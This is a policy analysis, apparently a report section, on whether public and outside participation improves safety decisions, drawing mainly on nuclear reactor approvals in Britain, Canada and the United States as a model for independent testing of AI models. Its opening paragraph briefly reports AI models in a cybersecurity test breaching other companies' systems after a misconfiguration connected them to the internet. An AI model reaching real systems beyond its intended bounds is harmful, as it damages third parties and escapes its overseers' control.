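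Testers can also make ordinary mistakes. Days before the White House finalised its framework, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems, Rozen reports. Anthropic's models were taking part in cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet, as Anthropic explained in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A second team of experts reviewing the set-up might have caught this error, which a public hearing might well have missed.

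The Federation of American Scientists wants that kind of expert review for the government's own standards. It proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. The government would still make the final decisions and would publish its criteria for choosing trusted partners. Using these centres would address much of the worry about leaks, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would pick them. A sceptic could fairly ask for at least one reviewer from outside the department.

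International commitments to independent checks are still vague. In November 2026, six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and said they would share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

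Britain wants to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of major economies. The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in November that the compact would cover independent checks and the disclosure of risks and incidents. A government could meet the commitment to independent checks by hiring a security-cleared contractor who reports to it in private. The public would benefit more directly from disclosure if developers had to disclose risks to everyone, not only to governments.

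## Whether outside participants change safety decisions

Private testing of AI models leaves out nearly everyone except the developer and the government. How much this reduces safety depends partly on whether outsiders change safety decisions when regulators let them participate. The best evidence comes from reactor approvals, because nuclear regulators publish many of the objections they receive and explain how they dealt with them.

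An objection can change a reactor's design, the conditions of its licence, the regulator's explanation of its decision, or the objector's trust in the regulator. Suppose a resident tells the regulator that a reactor's backup pumps could flood. The company might move the pumps to a higher floor. The regulator might instead accept the design but make the company inspect the flood barriers every month, or require nothing new but explain in its decision why it expects the pumps to stay dry. The resident might trust the regulator more after a proper answer, or less after a poor one.

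Outside participants have often obtained better explanations and sometimes new conditions, but clear cases in which they changed a reactor's design are much harder to find.

### The BWRX-300 in Britain

The BWRX-300 is a good test of outsiders' influence because regulators in several countries have examined the same basic design. The Tennessee Valley Authority's American application relies on much the same safety documents as the British assessment. Britain and Canada are the useful countries to compare because their regulators have published detailed findings on the reactor and on what the public said about it.

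The British inspectors did a great deal of work. According to the Office for Nuclear Regulation's *Generic Design Assessment of the BWRX-300* (2025), Step 2 covered 21 technical topics in a year. The company submitted more than 280 documents, ONR held more than 165 meetings and other exchanges with it, and the regulators sent it 181 queries. ONR also raised three regulatory observations, its formal notices of a potential shortfall:

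- The company had not shown that the reactor's separate control systems were different enough from each other. If two systems share a hidden fault, both could fail at once.
- It had not done enough to design the plant for eventual dismantling.
- It needed a better safety case for breaks more than 19 millimetres across in pipes that the reactor's valves cannot close off, or fail to.

The Environment Agency raised a fourth observation, about keeping different kinds of radioactive waste apart.

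The Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the GE Vernova Hitachi SMR* (2025) describes all seven comments the public sent. Two people offered to help the company achieve its goals, and the company referred them to its pages for suppliers. Two pointed out that documents were missing from its website. One asked for the names of people who worked there, and another asked about making hydrogen. Only one comment was about how the reactor works. The company says water circulates through the core naturally, because hot water rises and cooler water sinks, but the commenter noted that the reactor would need pumps in some temporary conditions.

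ONR reports that none of the seven comments directly affected its assessment, which is unsurprising because six had nothing to do with safety. The seventh, about pumps, was the kind of comment an open process should attract, but one example is not enough to show whether the process can make use of technical comments.

The comments could hardly have changed the design during the assessment, because the company fixed the design as it stood in March 2024 and chose not to bring later changes into GDA. It put matters that needed more work into "forward action plans", to be dealt with in a future British project or in the standard design. Even ONR's observations therefore led to agreed plans for further work, and any changes to the reactor would come later.

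### The objections at Darlington

The Canadian hearing on the same reactor drew much more technical criticism. Some of it came from groups with participant funding, including the Canadian Environmental Law Association, Northwatch and the Canadian Coalition for Nuclear Responsibility. The coalition made a joint submission with a company called Prolet, and Sunil Nijhawan, who intervened separately, raised many of the same points. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's decision records these objections, the answers to them, and the work that remained.

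| Objection | Answer at the hearing | Work still required |
|---|---|---|
| The two shutdown systems are not independent | The company said that either could shut the reactor down alone; staff said they were not fully independent | More information before the first hold point |
| The valves that seal off a broken pipe may be unreliable | There are two in a row, and each closes if it fails | An updated analysis of the uncertainties once the design is final |
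| An aircraft could hit the spent fuel pool, which sits above the reactor | The pool is in a highly protected part of the plant | An analysis of the building's strength before the first hold point |
| The containment building has no pressure relief valves | In an extreme accident, a diaphragm would burst and release steam into a pool of water | None specified in the answer |
| An accident at the older Darlington plant next door could affect the new one | Such an accident is very unlikely, and the plants share no systems | A final analysis showing that radiation from next door would not harm control-room workers |
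| The plant has too little emergency power | It has two standby diesel generators, and batteries that last 72 hours | Continued review as the design develops |

The dispute about shutdown shows how much an objection could influence a safety decision. Operators stop the nuclear reaction by pushing control rods, which absorb neutrons, into the core. The BWRX-300 has two drives for the rods, one using stored hydraulic pressure and the other using electric motors with batteries. Under Canadian guidance, a reactor should have two independent means of shutdown, and Ontario Power Generation (OPG) said the two drives met this expectation.

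The objectors pointed out that both drives move the same rods. If an accident bent part of the core and jammed the rods, a second drive might not help. OPG replied that a failure of one drive would not stop the other, and that the reactor had almost twice as many rods as it needed to shut down.

When the Commission asked its staff, they agreed with the objectors' main point that the two systems were not fully independent, because they shared the rods. The staff thought it very unlikely that both drives would fail, and they had already set up a team to decide whether the arrangement was an acceptable alternative to the usual approach. The reactor can also inject boron, which absorbs neutrons, if too few rods go in. The staff planned to review the boron system further when OPG submitted its detailed analysis of severe accidents.

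The Commission granted the licence before this question was resolved. OPG must provide more information before the regulator considers releasing the first hold point. The objectors got the staff to agree publicly that the systems were not fully independent, but did not get the shutdown system changed.

The Commission reached similar conclusions about the rest of the design. Seven intervenors, counting each joint submission as one, said the design was too incomplete to justify construction. OPG said the standard plant was 95% designed, and the staff said regulators elsewhere typically issue construction licences when a design is about 30% complete. The Commission replied that the law required enough information for this stage, not a complete design. It found that the preliminary analysis left enough safety margin to allow for later changes.

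Some objections were weaker. The coalition and Prolet said that the American regulator had refused to license the reactor because the design was incomplete. The staff replied that the Americans had not yet received an application to build one, which was true in January 2025. Northwatch noticed differences between the accident analysis for the BWRX-300 and the one for an earlier General Electric design. The staff explained that some of the accidents did not apply to the new reactor, while others appeared under different names. Such explanations are useful even when the objector was mistaken, because the next reader of the documents may notice the same thing.

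### Whether the regulators already knew

The objectors often raised sensible issues. ONR's inspectors independently chose to examine the repeated reliance on the same control rods, and concluded that a future safety case would need to cover it in more detail. They also welcomed the valves that seal off broken pipes as an innovation, but said the company would have to justify its "significant reliability claims" for them. Nijhawan and the coalition had questioned the reliability of the same valves at Darlington almost a year before ONR published its report.

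This agreement suggests that outsiders can identify real weaknesses in a reactor's safety case, but also that specialists would have found these particular weaknesses without their help.

The timing at Darlington also suggests that the interventions did not cause the staff's requirements. In their main submission, the Canadian staff listed the further work on shutdown, severe accidents and other subjects that OPG would have to finish before each hold point. That submission was due about two months before the interventions, though earlier letters or meetings could have influenced the staff.

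Regulators also learn from one another. OPG wanted to assume that certain strongly built pipes would not suddenly break, so that it would not have to analyse some of the effects of a break. The Canadian regulator's staff said OPG had not yet shown that this was as safe as the usual approach. Knowing that the company was doing more work on this for Canada gave ONR confidence that the gap in the British documents could be closed. If a Canadian intervenor persuaded the regulator to ask for a new analysis, that analysis could also improve the British safety case, and readers of the British report would not know where the idea came from.

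### Where the licence conditions came from

The Darlington licence contains four conditions written specifically for the project. They came from different places:

| Condition | Origin |
|---|---|
| Carry out the protective measures and commitments from the earlier environmental assessment | The review panel that reported in 2011, and the government's response to it |
| Run a programme to follow up the environmental assessment | The same assessment |
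| Get consent before passing each hold point | CNSC staff |
| Engage with Indigenous nations throughout the licence term | A request from the Michi Saagiig Nations |

One of the four conditions in this application therefore came from outside participants. It covers how the company deals with the nations and does not change the reactor. It can still affect safety and environmental protection, because the nations' knowledge of the area may influence what the company monitors.

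Participants also affected the handbook that explains how the staff will check compliance with the licence. The Saugeen Ojibway Nation, which had participant funding, wanted to rewrite the condition on waste management to require the company to keep all radioactive waste on the site for the life of the plant, and permanently if no disposal site became available. The staff refused because the construction licence does not allow any nuclear fuel on the site and no radioactive waste will arise under it. They agreed instead to add a line to the handbook requiring the company to honour commitments it had made to the nation in a letter.

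The Michi Saagiig Nations asked for changes to the handbook's section on engagement, and the staff redrafted it and promised to keep working with them on the wording. Neither the redraft nor the promise appears in the licence. Commitments in the handbook are less secure than those in the licence, but the Commission told the staff to report any changes to the handbook every year.

The environmental groups' objections led to no comparable condition on the reactor's physical design. One possible reason is that these groups have no constitutional right to consultation. Another is that promising to hold meetings costs a company much less than adding a second set of control rods, especially after years of design work. The Canadian hearing comes late enough that even a correct objection may be too expensive to accept in full, so the lack of design changes does not prove that the objections were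 poor.

### Seabrook's concrete

An American case gives clearer evidence that an outsider can change a safety condition. At the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire, a chemical process called alkali-silica reaction makes some of the concrete swell and crack. NextEra, the plant's operator, asked the NRC for a licence amendment approving a method of assessing and monitoring the affected structures.

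C-10, a citizens' group from nearby Massachusetts, got a contention admitted. It argued, with evidence from a concrete specialist, that the laboratory tests behind the method did not properly represent the concrete at Seabrook. The NRC's staff disagreed and issued the amendment in March 2019, before the hearing. In August 2020 the licensing board upheld the amendment but added four conditions, including more frequent monitoring and closer examination of concrete samples for internal cracks.

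The staff had already approved the amendment without those conditions, so the plant very likely would not have had them without C-10's participation. The Darlington record has no example this clear on a technical subject. The case also supports the main argument for adjudication, which is that judges must rule on a specific dispute.

C-10 won only part of its case. The board accepted the method the group had attacked, and NextEra kept its amendment. People also remember Seabrook because the intervenor achieved something, so the case is not evidence of how often intervenors do. A fair estimate would include groups whose contentions failed or became moot.

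### Comments on earlier British designs

British comments have a weaker record. The seven on the BWRX-300 had no more direct effect than the earlier ones on the Rolls-Royce SMR.

The UK HPR1000, the Chinese design, drew comments on a wider range of subjects. UK HPR1000's *Common comment themes* summarises them but gives no total. People asked about spent fuel, cyber attacks, climate change, childhood cancer and the involvement of a Chinese company. Many wanted to discuss the proposed power station at Bradwell in Essex, or whether Britain should build renewables instead. The company told them these subjects were outside GDA.

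A few commenters asked engineering questions. One asked why the reactor had no core catcher, a structure that would hold molten fuel if it burned through the bottom of the reactor vessel. The company answered that a core catcher was unnecessary because operators could flood the space around the vessel with water, which would keep the damaged core inside. Another asked why the turbine's cooling system differed from the one proposed at Bradwell, and learned that a company can adapt the generic design to a particular site.

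These answers improved the public explanation of the design. The company's summary mentions no comment that changed the reactor, although a company might not advertise such a change. ONR could easily settle this in future assessments by publishing a list of the comments that led an inspector to ask a question, and the result of each.

### The UK EPR's design changes

Public comments may have changed little, but British assessment can change a design, as it did with the UK EPR, the reactor under construction at Hinkley Point C.

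In January 2024 the EDF company building the plant said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, adding 35% more steel and 25% more concrete. Journalists repeated these figures and often blamed the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). ONR then investigated its own influence on the design and published the results in *ONR's Regulatory influence on the EPR Design in the UK* (2024).

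ONR could not identify all 7,000 changes. It believes about 5,000 date from the basic design work of 2014 to 2018 and another 2,000 from the detailed design in 2019. In its records, EDF classed only 7% of the detailed-design changes as significant, some of them because of cost or delay rather than nuclear safety. Many of the changes came from experience with other EPRs or from the site itself, and others concerned matters that different regulators handle.

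EDF and its partner Areva proposed 82 design changes during the generic design assessment. The Office for Nuclear Regulation had agreed 28 of them by the end of the fourth step, and the regulators accepted the other 54 while the companies resolved the remaining issues. Some of the changes came from the companies' own experience and others from challenges by the regulators.

ONR gives several examples of what its challenges achieved:

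- **Welds.** The companies added a short length of straight pipe to the main cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. ONR understands that future EPRs will keep this change.
- **Backup equipment.** ONR found that the companies had given some systems too low a safety rating. They revised their method, which led to more reliable equipment in some places and made the cooling of spent fuel and the last-resort diesel generators more robust.
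- **Control systems.** The control and safety systems all ran on software, and the two technologies behind them had come from the same company. ONR worried that one hidden error could disable both. Regulators in other countries reached similar views.

ONR says it did not prescribe the equipment changes. It challenged the method, and the companies worked out what to alter. Scrutiny can realistically affect a design in this indirect way, so tracing influence requires care. An inspector may follow up an outsider's good question, and the company may then propose a change under its own name.

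The study's obvious weakness is that ONR was judging itself. It had reason to play down its part in the cost of Hinkley Point C while taking credit for improvements to safety. EDF had the opposite incentive, to blame regulation for the project's problems. Still, the individual changes are specific enough to be convincing, and ONR admits they took more work than the companies had estimated.

Unlike commenters, the inspectors at Hinkley Point C could demand evidence, keep asking until they got it, and withhold acceptance. The problem with shared software also resembled ONR's later observation about control systems in the BWRX-300. Specialists who have seen one design fail on a point know to look for it in the next, an advantage that members of the public usually lack.

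### Canada's study of funded intervenors

The broadest study of whether outsiders are useful is Canada's evaluation of its own funding programme. The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Participant Funding Program Evaluation Final Report* covers the programme's first three financial years. Between September 2014 and April 2015, evaluators at the regulator reviewed documents and other research, compared the programme with those of two other federal agencies, analysed financial data, and carried out interviews and surveys.

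The evaluators counted the questions Commission members asked about each funded submission to measure whether the submissions were useful. They chose seven of the 12 hearings that funded groups had taken part in, including ones on nuclear plants, uranium mines and the Chalk River site.

| | Funded interventions | Other interventions |
|---|---|---|
| Number in the seven hearings | 31 | 156 |
| Average questions to the intervenor | 6.4 | 2.5 |
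| Average questions to the company | 7.6 | 1.4 |
| Average questions to the regulator's staff | 5.7 | 1.4 |

Funded groups made about 17% of the interventions but prompted 44% of the 1,467 questions. The difference was largest in questions to the company, which was asked more than five times as many questions about a funded intervention as about an unfunded one. This is good evidence that the members, on whom intervenors depend to pursue a point, paid attention to funded groups.

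The evaluation is weaker evidence that the grants caused funded groups to attract more questions. The funding committee picks applicants who seem likely to contribute something new, so these groups might have attracted more questions even without a grant. The evaluators did not compare them with unfunded groups of similar experience.

A member might ask a question because an intervenor has found a serious gap, or because the intervenor has made a mistake and the member wants the company to correct it. The staff told the evaluators that some interventions contained technical errors. The evaluators reasonably replied that correcting an error in public also gives the members more information. But the number of questions does not show how often intervenors found real gaps, and the evaluators did not count how many licences or designs changed.

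In 2013, Ontario Power Generation wanted to renew the licence for its Pickering nuclear plant, near Toronto. The Canadian Environmental Law Association received $4,500 and spent it mainly on help from junior law clerks. It argued that the authorities were badly prepared for a severe accident. It said they had not shown that they could evacuate people or communicate with them in an emergency, and had not distributed potassium iodide tablets widely enough in advance. The tablets help protect the thyroid from radioactive iodine.

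The Commission's members asked 12 questions in response. In its decision, the Commission said the association had "presented a thorough review of emergency management in Ontario". The evaluators concluded that much of the Commission's later direction on emergencies outside the plant reflected the discussion the association had started.

This is the best Canadian evidence that a funded group changed something that matters for safety, and it did so for very little money. However, the regulator's staff had recommended the example as a success, and the evaluators did not say which instructions would have been missing without the association. The subject may also have made it easier for the group to contribute, because a lawyer can find out whether a city has an evacuation plan without seeing the reactor's confidential design documents, and nearby residents know whether anyone has given them tablets.

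The evaluators' interviewees were not independent either, since 20 of the 24 worked for the regulator and the other four were current or former members of the funding committee. Twenty of the 24 thought the programme was on the right path. But of the 20 who discussed how working-level staff saw it, 16 worried that those staff considered it extra work without much value. Only about 11 of the 50 funding applicants surveyed replied.

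The evaluators found little interest among scientists and academics. Those who answered a separate survey tended to think the grants were too small and the deadlines too short for proper research. The evaluators recommended announcing opportunities earlier, and the regulator agreed to publish a five-year plan. If more scientists had taken part, the programme might have produced stronger technical objections. The evaluation covers a period when the programme was new and made few awards, so it is a poor guide to the much larger group of later recipients.

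### Effects that leave no record

The written record probably misses some of outsiders' influence. A company that expects an expert to attack its flood analysis in public has a reason to check the analysis first. If it finds and corrects a mistake before applying, the hearing record will not show the problem. The regulator's staff may prepare more carefully for the same reason. A procedure could therefore improve safety even if no intervenor ever won an argument.

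It is plausible that companies correct mistakes because they expect a hearing, but anyone defending a procedure with few visible results could make the same claim. Companies also correct mistakes because they expect the regulator's own specialists to find them, and because an accident would ruin them. A test would need to compare drafts from before and after a company learned that it would face a hearing, and companies rarely publish early drafts.

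Small interventions can also matter without changing a decision. Paul Sedran received the smallest grant at Darlington, and his firm, RESD, used its submission to analyse whether flowing steam or water might make the plant's condenser tubes vibrate. OPG gave him technical information and thanked him for the work. It said it had already considered vibration and would do a detailed calculation once the design was final. The engineers who do that calculation can compare their results with RESD's, but it would be hard to show later that RESD's analysis had made any difference.

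The Canadian objections may have been more numerous and more technical than the British ones because of the hearing and the funding, or because the plant had a site near people's homes. The Rolls-Royce consultation in 2027 will be a better test of the British approach, because that reactor now has a planned site too.

### Trust in the decision

The evidence about trust is the thinnest. Canada's funding programme ultimately aimed for public confidence in the regulator, but the evaluators concentrated on results expected sooner because the programme was so new. They did not measure whether ordinary Canadians trusted the regulator more.

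The recipients were mostly satisfied with how the programme treated them. In a survey by the programme's staff, 35 of 39 said that the regulator had handled their applications promptly and that the funding had helped them prepare effectively. The evaluators' survey of 11 applicants was less favourable. Four thought the requirements were clear and fair, and another four complained that the selection process was unclear or inconsistent.

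Participants can also be satisfied with a grant without trusting the regulator that awards it. The Canadian Environmental Law Association received money for Pickering in 2013 and again for Darlington, and the regulator praised its work. Years of participation had made the association a better-informed critic, but in 2026 its director still distrusted the CNSC enough to oppose giving it more power.

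## What public participation costs in time and money

Since outsiders have rarely changed a reactor's design, it matters how much time and money their involvement takes. Technical review takes up most of the time in a reactor approval. Public comments seem to have added little or no time to British design assessments. At Darlington in Canada, approval took 29 months, about seven of them after the regulator's staff had filed their main evidence for the public hearing. American hearings can add nine months or more, but few cases reach that stage.

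### How long approvals have taken

ONR's *Active assessments* records when each British assessment finished. For the four oldest, ONR gives only the year work began, so their lengths can only be given as ranges.

| Approval | Start | End | Months | Scope and pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK EPR, Britain | 2007 | December 2012 | 60–71 | Full design assessment |
| AP1000, Britain | 2007 | March 2017 | 111–122 | Full design assessment, with a pause of several years |
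| UK ABWR, Britain | 2013 | December 2017 | 48–59 | Full design assessment |
| UK HPR1000, Britain | 2017 | February 2022 | 50–61 | Full design assessment |
| BWRX-300, Britain | About the start of 2024 | December 2025 | Just under 24 | First two steps only |
| SMR-300, Britain | October 2023 | March 2026 | 29 | First two steps only |
| BWRX-300 at Darlington, Canada | October 2022 | April 2025 | 29 | Construction licence for a named company and site |
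| Seabrook concrete amendment, United States | March 2019, when staff approved it | August 2020, when the board ruled | 17 | Only the time between approval and ruling |

A full assessment used to take up to five years (Atkin, 2025, *World first as GE Vernova completes Step 2 generic design assessment*). The AP1000's assessment took about twice as long, largely because it was paused. A long pause can also create work, because the design and the technical standards may change before the assessment resumes.

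The SMR-300 is a small reactor from the American company Holtec. Atherton (2026), in *Holtec small modular reactor completes nuclear regulators design assessment*, says its review took "just over two years", but by the official dates it took 29 months, five more than Holtec had planned.

The two-step assessments were shorter mainly because they left out the detailed third step, which normally takes two years. They also left out the Environment Agency's public consultation, but that lasts at most 12 weeks, so it can't account for a saving of two or three years.

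Canada took about five months longer than Britain to decide on the same basic reactor design, the BWRX-300, even though the Canadian decision also covered the site and the company and included a week of hearings with intervenors. But Ontario Power Generation already had an environmental assessment and a licence to prepare the site at the start, and the Canadian staff were already reviewing the design privately. This suggests that a public hearing doesn't have to make an approval much slower, but it can't show how fast Canada would have been without one.

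### How much of that time the public adds

In Britain, the public comments while inspectors assess the design, so the assessment doesn't have to pause. The SMR-300 drew nine comments in about 15 months, according to the Environment Agency's *GDA Step 2 of the Holtec SMR-300 design* (2026), and these can't have taken up much of the 19-month step. Three were technical questions, for example about how the reactor removes heat, and Holtec referred the writers to documents on its website. The agency thought Holtec could have answered another comment, about radioactive waste, in more detail. The process takes little time partly because the company can answer briefly.

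The Environment Agency's consultation in Step 3 is more likely to delay a decision, because the agency must consider the responses before it decides. ONR's inspectors can continue their own work during the 12 weeks of consultation, so it delays the whole assessment only if the agency finishes last. The consultation on the Rolls-Royce SMR is opening 13 months later than planned, a delay more than four times as long as the consultation itself. The people waiting to respond are very unlikely to have caused that delay.

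At Darlington, the construction hearing began 23 months after the application. The regulator's staff had to file their main evidence about a month before the hearing began, and the Commission granted the licence seven months after that filing deadline. The hearing added at most those seven months, since without it the Commission's members would still have needed time to read the evidence, get answers to their own questions and write their reasons.

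The clearest delay from public participation at Darlington was the 14-week gap between the two parts of the hearing, which gave intervenors time to respond to the first. The separate hearing on the old environmental assessment, in January 2024, may also have caused some delay, but the staff could continue their technical review in the meantime.

The American evidence is about how long hearings last. Under the old rules, an evidentiary hearing generally began only after NRC staff had finished their review, so it could delay a licence that was otherwise ready. The NRC (2026) said its adjudications had historically "extended well past" the 12 to 18 months the president now allows for a whole licensing decision.

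We can't tell from that how often a hearing, rather than the staff's review, set the date of a decision. The NRC's forecasts suggest it would be rare. If about 15 proceedings a year attract hearing requests and a third of them reach an evidentiary hearing, only about five a year could be delayed at that stage, and some of those would not be. At Seabrook, the staff approved the amendment 17 months before the board ruled, so the plant's owner did not have to wait for the hearing to end.

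Much of the American delay came from holding the hearing last. If starting hearings earlier under the new rule works as intended, most objectors will be able to have one without delaying the licence.

### What regulators say causes delay

ONR lists nine factors that affect how long a design assessment takes, and public comments are not among them. The factors include the maturity of the design, the quality and timeliness of the company's documents, how quickly the company answers questions, and whether ONR has enough staff. ONR says the largest risk to completing an assessment is that the company fails to provide good documents on time. It also warns against significant design changes late in the process, because inspectors may have to revisit finished work.

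Holtec changed the SMR-300 design considerably before and during the assessment. In September 2023, a month before the assessment began, it doubled the reactor's planned output from about 160 to 320 megawatts. During Step 2 it removed a separate radioactive waste building and moved its functions into another building. The regulators ultimately assessed a version dated May 2025, nine months after Step 2 started. These changes explain the five extra months much more plausibly than nine public comments do, although the agency does not attribute the overrun to any one change.

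Design changes also prolong American hearings. The NRC says that parties often file new contentions because the applicant has amended its application. Counting contentions alone could therefore lead to blaming objectors for delays that began with the applicant.

Regulators have an interest in blaming companies. ONR's list is more believable because it includes ONR's own staffing, but a company might add that inspectors ask for too much. The British government's recent reforms centre on that complaint.

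### What regulators charge and intervenors receive

ONR recovers all its costs from the company, starting on the first day of Step 1. The company also pays for any outside research ONR commissions. The price is not fixed, so it rises with the length of the assessment and the number of problems inspectors find. ONR warns that the company's own costs will be "significantly higher" than ONR's charges.

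*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) criticises this system because ONR charges the same rate for junior and senior inspectors, and companies struggle to predict their bills. It recommends fixed prices where possible. British commenters receive no money, so the direct cost of their participation is mostly the time that the company and the regulators spend on their comments.

More than 40 of the Canadian regulator's staff took part in the Darlington hearing. If 40 of them had each spent just two working days on it, their time would have cost about C$200,000 at the regulator's hourly rate of C$335. The 11 grants to intervenors came to at most C$191,864, and the extra funding for consultation with First Nations to at most C$106,490. The funding programme's whole annual budget of C$925,000 is less than 1% of what the regulator plans to spend on nuclear regulation in 2026–27.

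The grants are therefore probably a small part of the cost of a hearing. The company and the intervenors also have to prepare. Most intervenors at Darlington had no grant, and nobody counts their unpaid time as a cost of the licence.

In the United States, the NRC estimated in March that its proposed changes to contested hearings would save $51.7 million over five years, and later estimated $67.4 million for the final rule. With about 15 contested proceedings a year, the later figure is roughly $900,000 per proceeding. This is only the saving from shortening hearings, so the full cost of each must be higher. That cost is serious for a small change to an existing plant but minor for a new power station costing billions.

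### The case that the process costs too much

Fingleton, an economist who led a government taskforce on nuclear regulation, makes the strongest case against the present British system. The taskforce's review, published in November 2025, argues that Britain has become the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects, and that regulation is central to the problem. A project needs approval from several bodies, any of which can stop it. Inspectors ask for precautions without weighing the cost to the whole project. Companies seldom object, because they fear delay and often have little financial reason to keep costs down.

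At Hinkley Point C, British regulators expected a third, non-computerised control system on top of the two that had satisfied French regulators. According to Fingleton, this required 76 more equipment cabinets for each reactor. The cabinets needed more cooling, and the cooling equipment needed two more floors in the buildings that house the safety systems. Designing the system took over a decade, and the extra equipment and space cost hundreds of millions of pounds.

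ONR counts its challenge to the shared software as a safety success, and it may well have been one. But a single technical judgement like this can cost far more than a public hearing. Specialists made the judgement, and Fingleton does not attribute it to public pressure.

Regulators also caused the delay at Winfrith, an old reactor site being dismantled in southern England. After four years of asbestos removal, responsibility passed to a different regulator, and the site's operator had to get a second asbestos licence although its contractor already had one. The change delayed the work by a year and cost about £8.5 million, but didn't alter how anyone did the work.

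Companies cause some of the excess caution themselves. One company told the taskforce that it had rejected a cheaper way of building in prefabricated sections, partly because it thought the regulator would object, but the regulator said nobody had asked it.

Fingleton's argument applies to public participation mainly through *judicial review*, in which a court examines whether a public body made a decision lawfully. Outsiders can challenge the Environment Agency's decisions much more easily than ONR's. Fingleton argues that the threat of a lawsuit makes officials and developers cautious, so they commission more studies than they need. If so, participation takes more time than the weeks set aside for it, because a regulator might spend months preparing for a challenge that nobody brings.

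This is a good argument for being careful about giving outsiders new rights to sue, but a weaker one against comments or hearings, which don't by themselves let anyone overturn a decision. Fingleton wants a new Commission for Nuclear Regulation to hear from regulators, companies and others in public before making major decisions, except where national security prevents it. The review suggests it could hold public hearings and points to the American and Canadian commissions as models. Its recommendation of two-year design assessments relies mainly on closer work with trusted foreign regulators, including joint reviews, and does not include cutting public comments.

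The UK government accepted all 47 recommendations in principle and set out its plans in March 2026. *Building our nuclear nation* (2026) promises a Nuclear Commission by summer 2028, with the narrower job of settling disagreements between regulators. The government will look at Canada's system when designing the commission, but its implementation plan leaves out public hearings. If the commission settled these disputes in private, it would lose one of the more attractive parts of Fingleton's proposal.

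The government is cutting participation at other stages of approval. It has already removed the legal requirement for developers of major projects to consult the public before applying for planning permission. It now plans to extend recent limits on judicial review to environmental permits and nuclear site licences, and to change the rules on legal costs to discourage weak claims. A person on Anglesey could therefore keep the right to comment on the Rolls-Royce SMR's design but find it harder to challenge the later decisions that allow its construction.

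### Replies to the review

ONR had already answered part of this criticism in its 2024 study of Hinkley Point C, which found that many of the plant's design changes had nothing to do with nuclear regulation. The government also disagreed with Fingleton on some points, including new legal deadlines for environmental permits. It rejected these because an agency that ran out of time might refuse a reasonable application that needed only a little longer. The same objection applies to strict deadlines for hearings, since a board may have to rule before it understands the evidence.

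Another weakness is that outsiders can't easily check the review's examples. Fingleton left out direct references to the evidence behind the case studies, partly so that people would speak openly. That is understandable, but readers can't tell whether a cheaper system at Hinkley Point C would have been as safe, or how often fear of a lawsuit changed a decision.

The government has been slow to carry out its own reforms. Wangmo (2026) reports in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, had found significant progress on only 10 of the 47 recommendations by the end of September 2026. Some decisions were more than 90 days late, a delay longer than a 12-week public consultation. Fingleton had named government indecision as one of the five main problems and reported that ONR needed two years to get an export licence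 for its work with the American regulator.

### What the durations can't show

Comparing the total length of approvals doesn't show how much time public participation adds, because approvals differ in too many other ways. A company may start with an unfinished design, pause because it has no customer, or already have permission to prepare the site. Countries that give the public stronger rights to participate also have different laws and numbers of inspectors. Even within Britain, the shorter assessments covered less.

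The savings from participation are just as hard to measure, because the time a company spends preparing for a hearing counts as a cost even if the preparation prevents an expensive repair later.

Regulators could make the direct delay much easier to measure by publishing the date their staff finished each review and were ready to recommend a decision. The time between that date and the decision would be the most that a hearing or consultation could have added at the end. The Darlington record nearly provides this date, and the British regulators could publish it for the Rolls-Royce SMR in 2027.

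## How much of the safety evidence outsiders can see

Safety calculations are harder for a regulator to publish than dates, because some contain trade secrets and a few could help someone attack a plant. Britain, Canada and the United States all withhold some of this evidence from the public, but they differ in who decides what to withhold and who can still read it. In Britain, the company redacts its own documents. In Canada, the applicant has to ask the tribunal to keep them confidential. In the United States, a party to the case can read some confidential documents if it agrees not to share them. AI developers mostly decide for themselves what to withhold, and nobody outside can overrule them.

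### Redaction by the company in Britain

Under the comments process, a company in GDA publishes its own safety, security and environmental submissions. ONR lets it hold back three kinds of information:

- *Commercially confidential information* means trade secrets, and anything else the company has marked as confidential whose publication would be likely to harm its commercial interests.
- *Export control information* is specific information that someone would need to develop, produce or use controlled nuclear goods.
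- *Sensitive nuclear information* is defined in an anti-terrorism law from 2001. It covers uranium enrichment, and activities at nuclear sites that the government thinks it must keep secret for national security.

Suppose one chapter describes the pumps that cool the core. The company might remove the shape of the pump blades as a trade secret and the route of the power cables as sensitive nuclear information, because a saboteur could use it to find and cut them. The pumps' flow rate is harder to classify. A competitor might learn something from it, but an outside engineer can't check the cooling calculation without it.

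The company behind a reactor design is the first to decide what the public can see. The company behind the UK HPR1000 "made judgements on areas to be redacted" before it published its documents, according to General Nuclear System Limited's *Step 3*. The regulators have the full versions and oversee the comments process, so they could object if a redaction hid something important. But the comments rules don't require anyone to check the redactions before publication, and they give readers no right of appeal. If someone asks about a missing passage, the company should answer as far as it can and explain why it removed it.

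Readers can also ask ONR for the document under freedom of information law or, for environmental information, the Environmental Information Regulations, and can complain to the Information Commissioner if ONR refuses. The environmental rules don't let a public body cite commercial confidentiality to withhold information about emissions. This helps people asking about radioactive discharges more than those asking about a component such as a pump. A complaint can take months, so the closing date for comments may pass before it is resolved.

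The company must keep its submissions online for as long as the design's acceptance lasts, currently ten years. Someone who missed the comment period can therefore still read them when a company applies to build the reactor nearby.

### Requests to the Commission in Canada

A Canadian applicant that wants a document kept secret has to persuade the Commission. Rule 12 of the Commission's rules of procedure lets it protect information that concerns national or nuclear security, that the company consistently treats as confidential, or that would be likely to endanger someone if published.

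Ontario Power Generation made five such requests for the Darlington construction hearing, according to the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *Record of Decision* (2025). The first, in March 2023, covered documents about how the company would build and commission the plant. Three more in July 2024 covered material connected with the company's and the staff's submissions. The last, on November 28, covered a report on the structure of the containment vessel and the reactor building.

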